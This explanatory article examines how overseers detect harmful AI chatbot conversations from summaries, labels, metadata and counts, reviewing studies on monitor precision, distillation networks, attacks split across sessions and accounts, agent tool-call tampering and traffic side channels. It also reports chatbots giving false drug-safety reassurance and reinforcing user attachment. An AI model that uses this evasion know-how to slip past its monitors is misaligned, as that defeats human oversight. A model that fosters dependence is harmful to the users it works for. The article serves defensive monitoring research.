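# Overseeing AI conversations through summaries and metadata

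## What an overseer can see when conversations are not read

Companies that run AI chatbots need to notice when a conversation does harm, and they usually have to do so without anyone reading it. Outside researchers, parents, employers and regulators are often in the same position. All these overseers work instead from machine-written summaries, topic labels, records of timing and volume, and counts over large groups of conversations. How much harm they can notice depends heavily on which of these they get.

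### One conversation at five levels of access

In an invented case, a woman who had knee surgery last week asks a chatbot at 11:40 p.m. whether she can take her sister's sleeping tablets, a benzodiazepine, with the opioid painkiller her surgeon prescribed. The chatbot replies that the combination is fine at normal doses. This is wrong because both drugs slow breathing, and together they can stop it. She thanks the chatbot and logs off after three minutes.

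An overseer who reads the full text sees both drugs and the false reassurance, and anyone with some pharmacy training would spot the mistake at once.

The next most detailed record is an interaction summary, a short machine-written account of a single exchange. It might read "user asked about combining an opioid with a benzodiazepine; assistant said this was safe" or "user asked about medication after surgery; assistant gave advice on doses". Both could accurately describe the same exchange, but only the first would alarm a reader. The second is likely if the summarising model makes the same mistake as the chatbot about the combination's safety, or if it is instructed to leave out medical details for privacy.

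A topic label is a category that a model assigns after processing the content, here perhaps "health". Real label sets can be coarser. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), which applied OpenAI's 24 categories to donated conversations, notes that "Practical Guidance" does not separate a question about symptoms from one about religious practice. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied about 250,000 conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, sorted into nine domains. A model also rated the stakes of each conversation. "Personal health and lifestyle guidance" had the second-lowest average, 1.19 on a scale from 0 to 3, just below creative content. That average may be right for the domain as a whole, but an overseer could not use it to identify the woman with the two drugs.

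Metadata means facts about a conversation other than its content, such as the account, the time of day, the three-minute length, the number of messages, the payment method, and the network address. An overseer who sees only these facts can't tell her question from one about boiling eggs.

The least detailed view is an aggregate count, where a user's conversation about a medicine adds one to a weekly total of health conversations. An overseer would look closer only if the total changed. It might not change even if the chatbot gave everyone the same wrong answer, since people ask about medicines whether the answers are good or bad.

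### Why overseers do not get the text

Overseers differ in how much they can see. A provider's safety team can usually read the full text of some conversations through restricted access. An employer may hold the logs of its own staff. Outside researchers tend to get categories and percentages, and a regulator may have only the figures that a provider publishes or must hand over. A parent could often read a teenager's conversations on the teenager's phone, but may have promised not to.

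Privacy is the most familiar reason not to read conversations. Zaman and Garimella (2026), in *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, found personal information in 34.5% of 1.24 million messages donated by ChatGPT users in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan. Removing the identifying parts gives only limited protection. The researchers dropped every message flagged as an explicit statement about traits such as the writer's age, gender or religion, then had a model guess the traits of 1,057 users from the remaining messages. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the model scored 0.86 for country, 0.76 for gender and 0.51 for age bracket. It relied on stereotypes and misclassified half of the women as men. A provider that shares "anonymised" logs therefore exposes some users and risks false conclusions about others.

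Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024) wrote in *Clio* that users send millions of messages a day, far more than any team could meaningfully analyse. Social media moderators often have 10 to 30 seconds to make a decision. At 30 seconds each, reviewing a million messages would take just over a thousand eight-hour shifts.

Reading conversations can also harm the reader. Spence and DeMarco (2025), in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles*, surveyed 160 of the roughly 200 moderators at one company and found moderate to severe psychological distress in 24.4% of them. Moderators who saw distressing material daily were worse off than those who saw it weekly or monthly. The survey didn't compare moderators with people in other jobs, and what moderators see, including images and video, differs from a chatbot's logs. Red-teamers, who provoke AI models into harmful output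 to test them, are a closer comparison. Pendse, Gergle and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, collect reports of nightmares, intrusive thoughts and guilt among red-teamers, but also cite an Anthropic study whose red-teamers felt positively about the work.

Outsiders face a commercial obstacle as well, which Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge: competitors could learn about a provider's customers from its usage data.

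Encryption can prevent an overseer from reading conversations. With end-to-end encryption, only the people in a conversation can read it, and the messaging service that carries it cannot. A chatbot is different because the model needs readable text to respond. A provider can still encrypt the stored copy under a key that only the customer holds, or process the text inside hardware that hides it from the machine's operator (confidential computing).

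### Contracts under which the provider keeps nothing

Some business customers get a stronger promise, called zero data retention. Anthropic's *API and data retention* defines it as not storing customer data after returning the response, except to comply with the law or combat misuse. Without such a contract, OpenAI by default keeps logs for up to 30 days, and these may include prompts and responses.

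Zero retention has exceptions. Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers, the models that check conversations for prohibited use. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them. OpenAI's terms also let it withdraw zero retention from a specific customer for a specific model, after notice, if it sees a severe risk. Its staff may then read what its classifiers flag.

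The contract makes a signal less useful to an overseer. If the woman had asked her question through the app of a hospital with such a contract, a classifier might have flagged the exchange as it happened, but nobody at the provider could have gone back the next morning to see whether the flag was right. Conversations like hers may also be missing from the totals. Anthropic's *Clio* (2024) notes in a footnote that the company's analysis excludes certain accounts, including those of trusted organisations with zero-retention agreements.

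From June 9, 2026, Anthropic required 30 days of data retention for its most capable models, even for customers who previously had zero retention. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that classifiers can detect some misuse, such as an espionage or extortion campaign, only by analyzing many requests together. By default, no employee can read the retained text. A small group of approved reviewers can read it in certain cases, such as after an automated flag, and a log they cannot alter records each access.

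OpenAI took a different approach, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) compares with Anthropic's. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated systems that look for patterns across related interactions while the text stays on the customer's machines, or on OpenAI's machines encrypted with the customer's key. OpenAI's staff receive an alert's category and severity but none of the text. Anthropic has since announced a similar arrangement in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*. Business customers can keep the logs in their own cloud accounts, and their staff receive the flags, so the employer can read the conversations but the provider cannot.

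As of November 2026, the 30-day rule remained Anthropic's default for these models, with a temporary zero-retention option for eligible customers. Anthropic's *Covered Models* adds that real-time safety classifiers apply to all traffic.

### Two uses of a summary

Summaries are used in two quite different arrangements, and readers can easily mistake a description of one for a description of the other.

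A safety team uses summaries to decide which conversations to open. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, by Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, describes how this works at Anthropic. A model summarises each exchange and then summarises the summaries (hierarchical summarisation), and authorised staff follow citations in the resulting report back to the original conversations. The summaries have the same access restrictions as the conversations and are meant to save reviewers' time. If the summary of the medicines conversation is vague and a reviewer finds that odd, they can open the conversation.

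Outside researchers receive summaries of conversations but cannot read the text. In spring 2026, Anthropic let three research groups study its usage data through Anthropic Insights, the tool formerly called Clio. A researcher writes a question, Claude answers it for every conversation, and the researcher receives a list of categories with the percentage of conversations in each. Anthropic (2026) concedes that a badly worded question can put conversations into categories that misrepresent them, and that these errors are hard to catch because no one can read the conversations.

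Shao and colleagues, one of the three groups, received their 249,834 conversations as 891 clusters of conversations with similar descriptions. They say they could not examine individual exchanges. They tested their questions beforehand on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. For each question, they labelled ten conversations by hand and compared the model's labels with their own. Agreement started at 56%, and they rewrote the instructions until it reached 100%. This is a weak check, because they tuned the instructions on the same conversations that they scored. WildChat is also unrepresentative. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) compared it with traffic from Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found it heavily skewed towards highly proficient users. Anthropic reports that some questions that had worked on WildChat produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic.

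A mistake in a summary written for a safety team wastes a reviewer's time or makes the team miss a case, while a mistake in a summary used for research ends up in a published percentage. The two uses get confused partly because one tool can serve both. Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* explains that research runs give employees no access to raw conversations, while a different version for safety work produces results that a few authorised staff can link to individual accounts.

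### What "nobody reads it" means

When conversations are "not read", it usually means that software processes them but no person reads them. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) studied conversations in which AI use may weaken people's control over their own lives. Automated classifiers processed transcripts from a sample of 1,499,397 Claude interactions, and no human reviewed the raw content. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), Google analysts could not view any images or conversations. Software grouped the conversations and wrote descriptions of the groups under differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one record barely changes the probability of any output.

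An overseer can see some metadata without any processing of a conversation's content, but the word is also used for labels that depend on such processing. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic on the model marketplace OpenRouter, had no access to prompts or outputs. It did have category labels that a Google text classifier had assigned to prompts, and it calls those labels "effectively metadata". OpenAI's data terms likewise describe classifier outputs as metadata derived from customer content. The word is clearer when kept for facts that exist without any processing of the content. In Clio, for example, the number of turns in a conversation would count as metadata because the system computes it directly, but the topic would not, because the system needs a model to find it.

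The distinction matters to a user who wants to know whether anything has processed her words. It also matters to an overseer, because a model that processes every word still returns only what its instructions call for. Anthropic gives the example of a researcher asking, "What type of guidance is this person asking for?" Claude could process the entire medicines conversation and correctly answer just "health".

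### Four measures of detection

Suppose that 10,000 people ask a chatbot about medicines and 100 of them get a dangerous answer. A monitor flags some of the conversations:

| | Dangerous answer | Harmless answer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 495 | 575 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 9,405 | 9,425 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all conversations that are harmful, here 100 in 10,000, or 1%. *Recall* is the share of harmful conversations that the monitor flags, here 80 in 100, or 80%. The *false positive rate* is the share of harmless conversations that the monitor flags, here 495 in 9,900, or 5%. *Precision* is the share of flagged conversations that are harmful, here 80 in 575, or only about 14%.

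People often mistake the false positive rate for the share of flags that are wrong. In the table the first is 5% and the second is 86%. The gap comes from the base rate, as the formula makes plain:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

If only 10 of the 10,000 answers were dangerous, the same monitor would catch 8 of them but also flag about 500 harmless conversations, so its precision would drop below 2%.

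Low precision wastes reviewers' time and intrudes on users' privacy. A reviewer who opens all 575 flagged conversations needlessly reads 495 people's medical questions. In practice, Anthropic found that its classifiers had wrongly flagged job seekers asking for advice on their own résumés and players discussing combat statistics in *Dungeons & Dragons*.

The 20 dangerous answers that the monitor missed are harder to count. To find them, someone would have to open unflagged conversations, of which there were 9,425. Sumers and colleagues describe human review of unflagged traffic as impractical at the scale of modern AI use and a potential privacy concern in itself.

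## Deciding which harms the signals can reveal

Before building a monitor, an overseer has to decide which harms it should catch, and that depends on the signal. A signal helps only if some value, such as a label, an hour of the day or a number of linked accounts, turns up more often in harmful conversations than in harmless ones. The weekly count of health conversations, for example, doesn't help detect the dangerous advice about sleeping tablets and painkillers, because it counts harmful and harmless conversations alike.

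### Harm by volume or coordination

A spam network does harm through scale. Tamkin and colleagues describe a large cluster of conversations in which many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, so a reviewer reading just one would have had no reason to object. Anthropic removed the accounts because they were working together. It found another network because many accounts used the same complicated prompt to start sexually explicit role-play. Explicit content breaks the rules, but Anthropic doesn't usually remove an account for one violation. It removed these accounts because they were coordinated.

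Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes a much larger case. Distillation means training a weaker model on the outputs of a stronger one. Anthropic accused three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude in breach of its terms, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. A busy programmer might also reach the average of roughly 670 exchanges per account, so the links between accounts were more revealing. DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and had synchronized traffic. A typical prompt asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst, which many honest customers might do, but variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts.

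Harmless groups coordinate too. Students with the same assignment send near-identical prompts within the same hour, and a company may pay for hundreds of accounts with one card. An overseer looking for coordination therefore has to compare suspicious groups with harmless groups, not with harmless individuals. Operators can also make their accounts look less alike. Anthropic says Moonshot's mix of account types made its campaign harder to recognise as a single operation.

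### Harm by subject

A request for bomb-making instructions is harmful because of its subject, so a topic label can identify it if the label is narrow enough. The label "making explosives" would separate the request from the homework questions grouped under "chemistry", but it would also include questions from mining engineers, thriller writers and people who have just read about an attack in the news.

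A topic label works better when fewer harmless people discuss the topic. Few people have an innocent reason to ask how to make a nerve agent at home, but many people have innocent reasons to ask about computer security. Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers wrongly flagged several clusters of programming questions that only bordered on security. The same classifiers often missed sexually explicit material when a user asked Claude to translate it. Those classifiers process the text itself, so an overseer who has only a topic label should expect to do worse.

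Someone also has to think of the narrow label in advance, because Clio's clustering is not useful for finding a single extreme case, as its makers acknowledge.

### Harm in the detail of an answer

Some harm depends on a few words. A chatbot may give a dose of 50 milligrams where 5 is correct, and one altered line in a computer program can let an intruder in. A chatbot that encourages a user's suicidal thoughts and one that persuades him to call a friend may both produce a long late-night conversation labeled "emotional support".

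Zavrak (2026), in *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, measured how much monitors miss in such cases when they see only metadata. The study used records of AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with tools such as files, databases and web search. The main dataset held 605 normal sessions and 3,797 in which an attacker had altered what the agent sent to a tool, what the tool returned, or both. Some monitors received only the tool names, the length of each response and a numeric code derived from the inputs. Others received a numerical representation of the text. Zavrak scored each monitor by the chance that it would rate a random attacked session as more suspicious than a random normal one, so guessing scores 0.5. The same type of model scored 0.64 with metadata and 0.917 with content.

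The metadata monitor scored far higher, at 0.90, in a less careful test where the same tasks appeared in both the training and the test data. The monitor could score well there by recognising tasks instead of attacks. On unfamiliar tasks, it lost most of its advantage over guessing. An overseer who tests a metadata monitor on familiar traffic could easily overestimate it in the same way.

Monitors with access to content also missed attacks. In one test run, the content monitor caught 37% of attacks that changed only an input, for example by swapping one file path for another, and 87% of those that changed both input and output. On a second dataset, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the same type of monitor scored only 0.76. The 0.917 on the main dataset may also be too high, because all the attacked sessions there came from one AI model and the normal ones from eight, so the monitor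 may have partly learned that model's style.

A reviewer can miss a flaw in code even when they can read the code. Isak and Dressman (2026), in *Magnet*, cite a benchmark in which AI reviewers approved roughly one in four code changes that contained a planted vulnerability.

### Harm spread over many innocuous requests

Some users split a harmful project into pieces that each look ordinary. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) describes an espionage campaign against thirty targets in which the attackers gave Claude small tasks that looked like defensive security work. Anthropic later identified the campaign by combining evidence from separate sessions.

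Isak and Dressman tested how much it helps to pool one user's conversations. They ran three detectors on 336 scenarios, a balanced mix of attacks and harmless use. The first judged each conversation alone. Of its flags, 96.2% were correct, but it caught only 44.6% of the attacks. The second picked out the 20 most suspicious messages from a user's whole history and had a model judge them together. It caught 72.0% of the attacks.

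The paper's own method, Magnet, caught 75.0%. It uses expert-written checklists that break known attacks into components. For each conversation, a model marks the components that the AI's outputs supplied. These marks stay on the user's record, so harmless conversations in between can't dilute them. The system flags the user once the record covers a set share of any one attack. Most of the improvement over the first detector evidently came from pooling by user, since the simpler pooled method did nearly as well.

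The test covered only two kinds of attack, with an attacker who used a single account. A checklist also can't catch a plan that no expert has written down. Precision was high partly because the test set was balanced, and it would be lower in real traffic, where attacks are rare.

An attacker who uses several accounts can evade a monitor that pools conversations by user. Brown and colleagues hid simulated attacks of this kind in a stream of harmless conversations. Their monitor groups similar conversations from different accounts as they arrive, and when enough suspicion builds up in a group, a language model examines the evidence together. With 100 harmless conversations for every harmful one, the monitor caught 65.8% of the attack campaigns at a false positive rate of 1.47%. A monitor that scored each conversation separately caught 55% at the same false positive rate, so many of the campaigns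 included conversations that looked suspicious on their own. In a stream of 27,200 harmless conversations, either monitor would wrongly refuse about 400. The advantage of grouping shrinks as harmless traffic grows very large, and the researchers say a determined attacker can still hide evidence.

If the pieces go to different companies' models, no single provider has all of them. Tamkin and colleagues list this among the cases that Clio might miss.

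### When the model fails and the user has done nothing wrong

In the medicines conversation, the harm comes from the chatbot's reply rather than from misuse by the user. The woman's account is ordinary, she pays with her own card and her question is sensible, so a monitor for suspicious users would not flag her. If the chatbot gives everyone the same wrong answer, there is no unusual group of users to find either. However, the provider can often reproduce such failures by asking its own model the question, without looking at any user's conversation.

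Psychological harm is harder to detect, because even the full text of a conversation may not show whether it has happened. Akpinar, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Risk, Not Harm*, point out that this kind of harm depends on the user's circumstances and may build up over many conversations. A single affectionate reply could be harmless to one person and part of a damaging dependence for another. The difference depends partly on details of the users' lives that no record of the conversation contains.

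The Microsoft researchers therefore measure what the model does. They chose eight behaviours that could plausibly lead to harm, including claiming to have emotions, asking the user to stay for the model's own sake, presenting itself as better than human company and promising to agree whatever happens. A lightweight classifier screens each AI response, and a language model checks those the classifier flags. On human-labelled responses, this two-stage detector reached an average precision of 0.86 and recall of 0.76.

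The detector flagged at least one behaviour in 1.5% of responses in a sample from WildChat, and in 14.9% of responses in chat logs chosen because they showed signs of delusion. In those logs the behaviours came in runs. After the chatbot had reinforced the user's attachment once, it was about seven times as likely as usual to do so again in its next response. An overseer could use runs of flags to identify conversations that deserve attention. Akpinar and colleagues warn against treating flags as evidence that any particular user was harmed, and they have not yet tested which patterns predict harm.

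### What a label or summary can hold

A label or summary that a model computes from a conversation's text can lose information about harm but can't add any. Information theory calls this the data-processing inequality. Let H stand for whether a conversation is harmful, Y for its full text, and Z for the label or summary. The mutual information I(H;Y) measures, in bits, how much the text reduces uncertainty about whether the conversation is harmful. The inequality is then:

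I(H;Y) ≥ I(H;Z)

It holds whenever Z depends on H only through the text. Xie, in *Lecture 4*, puts the result in words: "No clever manipulation of the data can improve inference." The proof is short. The information that text and label hold together can be split in two ways:

I(H;Y,Z) = I(H;Z) + I(H;Y|Z) = I(H;Y) + I(H;Z|Y)

The last term is the information about H that the label adds for someone who already has the text. The label adds none, so the term is zero and I(H;Y) is larger than I(H;Z) by exactly I(H;Y|Z). This difference is the information about H that someone with only the label would gain by reading the text. If the label is "health", the difference includes the names of both drugs and the false reassurance, which even a better model for analysing labels can't recover.

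The difference can also be zero. Xie gives the example of a bent coin, where the number of heads in a series of tosses is as good as the full list for estimating how often the coin lands heads. Similarly, if a one-word answer to "Did the assistant approve a dangerous combination of drugs?" were always correct, it could preserve everything the text holds about that harm while revealing much less about the patient than a transcript. But the overseer has to know which harm to ask about, and the answer would be useless for finding any other.

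The inequality is about what an ideal reader could conclude, and that reader already knows any pharmacology needed to understand the transcript. A real overseer may know less pharmacology than the summarising model, and may then learn more from two good sentences of summary than from the transcript.

### What timing and account links add

The inequality doesn't cover facts that come from outside the text. Suppose an honest shop owner and a spammer each ask a chatbot for the same twenty keywords about garden furniture. The texts are identical, so reading them can't tell you which person is the spammer. Metadata can, if the spammer's request is one of 500 that arrived within an hour from accounts with the same payment card.

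With T for timing and account links, the information in both sources together is:

I(H;Y,T) = I(H;Y) + I(H;T|Y)

The second term measures how much timing and links add for someone who has already read the text. It could be large for the garden furniture requests and is probably close to zero for the medicines conversation. So even a safety team with full access to the text needs timing and links to find a spam network.

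A fact that is uninformative alone can also become informative when combined with another. Xie illustrates this with two fair coins. The first toss doesn't help predict the second unless the total number of heads is also known. If the total is one and the first coin landed heads, the second must have landed tails. Likewise, an ordinary prompt may be no evidence of misuse until an overseer learns how many linked accounts have sent it.

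### How much harm a label can catch

The inequality establishes that a label can lose information, but not how much detection suffers. For that, the overseer needs to know how often each label occurs among harmful and harmless conversations. In this invented example there are three labels:

| Label | Share of harmful conversations | Share of harmless conversations | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
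| Health | 50% | 30% | 5/3, or about 1.67 |
| Coding | 20% | 50% | 0.4 |
| Role-play | 30% | 20% | 1.5 |

A label's likelihood ratio is the share of harmful conversations that have the label divided by the share of harmless conversations that have it. Health has the highest ratio, so it is the best label to flag. Flagging every health conversation would catch half of the harmful conversations, but it would also flag 30% of the harmless ones.

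Suppose the overseer can accept a false positive rate of only 1%. They can then flag only some of the health conversations, and they have to choose at random because all of them have the same label. Flagging one in thirty lowers the false positive rate from 30% to 1%, but it also lowers recall from 50% to about 1.7%.

No rule based on these labels can do better. Any such rule flags a certain fraction of the conversations under each label, and each label's contribution to recall equals its contribution to the false positive rate multiplied by its likelihood ratio. None of the ratios exceeds 5/3, so:

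recall ≤ largest likelihood ratio × false positive rate = 5/3 × 1% ≈ 1.7%

Flagging conversations at random would catch 1% of the harmful ones. If 100 of 10,000 conversations are harmful, the best rule catches one or two of them and also flags about 99 harmless conversations.

The same limit applies to combinations of signals if each combination of label, hour and length counts as one value. A monitor with 80% recall and a 5% false positive rate needs a value at least 16 times as common among harmful conversations as among harmless ones, or at least 80 times as common if the false positive rate is 1%. Differential privacy is designed to impose a similar limit.

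Narrow labels can reach such ratios. If the label "combining opioids with sedatives" applied to 5% of harmful conversations and 0.05% of harmless ones, its ratio would be 100. The overseer could reasonably flag every conversation with that label, but would catch only 5% of the harmful ones. To catch more, an overseer may need many narrow labels, each for a harm that someone has thought of.

Even a narrow label can fail to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones. Suppose another patient asks the woman's question about the same two drugs, also at 11:40 p.m. The chatbot tells him not to combine them and to call his surgeon's office. He thanks it and logs off after three minutes. The two conversations have the same label, hour, length and number of messages, but one is helpful and the other could kill someone. Any rule that uses only these facts must be equally likely to flag either conversation,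 and more data of the same kind or a more powerful model wouldn't change that. If every combination of these facts were as common among dangerous answers as among harmless ones, every likelihood ratio would be 1 and the monitor would do no better than chance.

Before building anything, an overseer can check whether a signal would reveal a harm by writing a harmful conversation and the most similar harmless one, then comparing what the signal would contain for each. An interaction summary distinguishes the two only if it records what the chatbot answered.

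### Which signals suit which harms

The table shows how well the signals an overseer might have reveal each of the four kinds of harm. A narrower label, or a summary focused on one harm, would improve some of the entries.

| Kind of harm | Timing, volume and account links | Topic label | Summary of one conversation | Record pooled across conversations | Aggregate count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
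| Volume or coordination, such as a spam network | Strong | Weak alone; useful when many linked accounts share a narrow topic | Weak | Strong if it covers linked accounts | Only if the network is large enough to change the total |
| Subject, such as requests about explosives | Weak | Strong if the label is narrow and few harmless users share it | Strong if it names the subject | Strong, especially for repeated requests | Can show a trend, but not which conversations to open |
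| Detail of an answer, such as a wrong dose, encouragement of self-harm or a flaw in code | Very weak | Very weak | Useful only if it records the detail | Useful for behaviour that recurs, if the summaries record it | Useful only if it counts the detail itself |
| Many innocuous requests that add up to harm | Useful for linking accounts, but weak alone | Weak | Weak to moderate | Best available, if the overseer can link the pieces | Very weak |

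## Flagging accounts by timing, volume and connections

An AI service records when each account sends requests, how many it sends and who pays, at least for billing. It can use the same records to look for abuse without processing the text of any conversation, much as telephone companies do to catch fraud. The usual output is an anomaly flag, which the system sets automatically when an account departs from an expected pattern.

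### From records to a flag

The overseer first picks features, the measurable facts that go into a score. Obvious features include request rate, hours of activity, and payment and network details. Prompt length also helps, because a program that fills in one template thousands of times produces prompts of nearly the same length. *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), an advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI, adds new accounts that go straight to maximum usage, throughput on the scale of a large company, and usage out of proportion to the subscription. The last could reveal a team of developers sharing one premium subscription.

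The overseer then needs a baseline for normal behavior. An account's own history works well for spotting a stolen account, such as one that used to send ten messages every evening and suddenly sends thousands at 4 a.m. It works badly for an account opened to abuse the service, because that account has behaved the same way since its first day. A better baseline for those accounts is a peer group, such as other new accounts on the same plan. The choice of peers matters a lot, because a software company's automated account looks unusual compared with home users but normal compared with other software companies.

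A score measures how far the account is from its baseline. Request rates are very uneven, with a few accounts sending hundreds of times more than most, so it makes sense to compare logarithms:

score = (log₁₀ of the account's daily requests − median of the same figure among its peers) ÷ spread among its peers

If the median peer sends 40 requests a day and the spread is 0.4, an account that sends 850 scores about 3.3. If the logarithms followed a bell curve, roughly one harmless account in 2,200 would score that high. Real usage tends to have longer tails, so the true share is probably larger. The overseer can add up scores for several features, but should be careful with correlated features. A busy account is usually active at more hours of the day, so adding both scores counts the same fact twice.

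Unusual behaviour can be a poor guide on its own. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *Detecting Shadow AI*, tested ways for employers to find AI agents that staff run on work computers without permission. Two rules that used only the pattern of processes and connections flagged every harmless "behavioural twin", meaning the same program talking to a service with no AI in it. A detector that also checked which service the program was talking to flagged none of the twins, and it found each of the 12 test agents in most of its five runs. The tests used one workstation, so they can't give error rates for a real company, but the twins are a good way to check any behavioural rule.

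Connections between accounts can partly show an AI service who is behind them. The overseer links any two accounts that share a payment card, device or network address. Forty accounts on one card are probably related, but a single network address may serve a university with 40,000 students. The overseer can give a shared fact less weight the more accounts share it, so that one busy address doesn't group thousands of strangers together. The overseer can then score whole groups, for example on whether the accounts opened within the same hour or become inactive in the same minute.

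Finally someone has to set the threshold above which a score becomes a flag.

### Why most flags are wrong

Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 100 are harmful. Its monitor has a recall of 90% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, so:

true flags = 100 × 90% = 90

false flags = 9,999,900 × 0.1% ≈ 10,000

precision = 90 ÷ (90 + 10,000) ≈ 0.9%

A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each flagged account would need about 210 eight-hour days to check them all. For half of the flags to be right, the false positive rate would have to fall to about nine in a million with no loss of recall.

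Anthropic's classifier for attempts to extract Claude's reasoning has a false positive rate below 0.1%, according to *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*, a Chinese news report (许, 2026). That classifier analyzes the exchanges between user and model, so matching its rate would be a good result for a monitor limited to timing and payment records.

The number of false flags also depends on how often the monitor runs. If it scores every account once a day, a 0.1% false positive rate produces 10,000 false flags a day. If each day's errors were independent, a harmless user would have about a 31% chance of being flagged at least once within a year. In practice the errors aren't independent, because the monitor tends to flag the same people repeatedly, such as nurses who work night shifts or novelists who paste in whole chapters.

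Linking accounts helps when the harmful ones are connected. Suppose the 100 harmful accounts form a single network, and the service has 20,000 groups of accounts that share payment details, nearly all of them companies and schools. At the same false positive rate, the monitor would flag about 20 harmless groups and probably the network. A small team could check those in a few days. If the 100 accounts belong to 100 unconnected people, the overseer still has 10,000 false flags to check.

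The right threshold also depends on what happens after an account is flagged. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes one option that doesn't require reading conversations. When signals suggest resale or use from an unsupported country, the company's systems can require the user to verify their identity, and Anthropic bans accounts that fail. An innocent customer flagged by mistake then faces an identity check, which is unwelcome but much better than a ban. Another option is to run flagged accounts through a second filter before anyone looks at them.

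### What encrypted traffic reveals

Timing and size can also reveal something about what people are discussing. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested what someone watching a network, such as an internet provider or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi, could learn from encrypted chatbot traffic. Many chatbots send their replies a word or a few words at a time. Encryption hides the words, but each packet's length still equals the length of its text plus a constant. An observer can therefore see the sequence of packet lengths and the time between packets.

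The two Microsoft researchers chose one target topic, whether money laundering is legal. They wrote 100 versions of the question with a language model's help and put each to 28 AI models 100 times, mixed with 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained three kinds of classifier to recognise the topic from the packets and tested them on 20 versions held back from training. They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. A perfect classifier scores 100%, and the researchers put the score for guessing at 50%.

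For 17 of the 28 models, the best classifier scored above 97%. The lowest result was 71%. Most of the accuracy came from packet sizes. On Mistral Large, one classifier scored 100.0% with sizes alone and 64.3% with timing alone. Across all 28 models, it averaged about 71% with timing alone.

Those scores come from data in which the target topic was common. A government looking for a rare topic would face odds closer to those in the account example above, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to 10,000 unrelated conversations for every one on the topic. Projected precision was 100% for 17 models when the classifier caught between 5% and 20% of the target conversations. For eight of those models, it was still 100% when the classifier caught half.

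The 100% precision figure needs caution because it is extrapolated from far fewer than 10,000 unrelated questions. For four models, precision drops from 100% at 20% recall to 10.5% at 50% recall. A single false alarm among about 2,340 unrelated test questions, a fifth of the 11,716, would produce that drop. So 100% seems to mean that the classifier made no mistakes on a couple of thousand questions. By the usual statistical rule, that result is compatible with a true false positive rate as high as 0.13%, which would put precision at 20% recall below 2%. The researchers advise a conservative reading. They also think a real attacker could do better than they did, with more training data and several conversations from the same person.

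All the results predate the defences that OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI had deployed by November 2025. By then, some other providers had declined to act or hadn't replied. One defence, which adds random padding to each packet, lowered the score only from 97.5% to 92.9% in a test on one model, though the researchers judged that this probably removed the practical risk from current techniques.

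### What the choice of model reveals

A company that stops logging prompts may still have records that hint at what the prompts were about. Many businesses send their AI requests through a router, software that passes easy requests to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive one. The log often shows which model answered. This information is stored in the same billing records as the time and cost, though it isn't pure metadata, because the router has to process the request to choose a model. Chen (2026), in *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata*, measured what these choices reveal, using 1.7 million real requests from two public collections.

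Chen set RouteLLM, an open-source router, to send half of ordinary requests to the stronger model, and compared sensitive requests with ordinary ones of similar length. Harassment and self-harm requests reached the stronger model 19 percentage points less often and medical requests 31 points less often, while sexual requests reached it 10 points more often. A second router sent all four kinds to the stronger model less often, so an observer would have to know how the particular router behaves to interpret its choices.

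One such choice proves very little, but a user leaves many. If *a* is the share of requests that reach the stronger model among people who often ask medical questions, and *b* the share among people who never do, then a user with *k* such requests out of *T* gets the score:

k × log(a ÷ b) + (T − k) × log((1 − a) ÷ (1 − b))

If *a* is 30% and *b* is 50%, which are invented values, a count of 6 out of 20 is about five times as probable for someone in the first group as for someone in the second. If 1% of users ask medical questions often, that count only raises the probability that this user is one of them from 1% to about 5%.

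On real data, 20 RouteLLM choices separated frequent medical askers from users with no medical requests with a score of 0.71, where guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. This fell short of the 0.75 target Chen had set beforehand. The result is also uncertain because only about 70% of the requests that an AI model labelled as medical were actually medical. With a router that sorts requests by subject and has a "health" category, the score was 0.92, which Chen treats as an upper estimate. More records wouldn't necessarily make it possible to tell the groups apart with certainty, since people within each group differ in how often they get the stronger model.

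Both studies measured how well a conversation's topic could be detected, so their scores may be a poor guide to detecting harm. McDonald and Bar Or's target questions included "Is money laundering illegal?", which a bank trainee is at least as likely to ask as a criminal, so even a perfect detector for that question would be bad at identifying money launderers.

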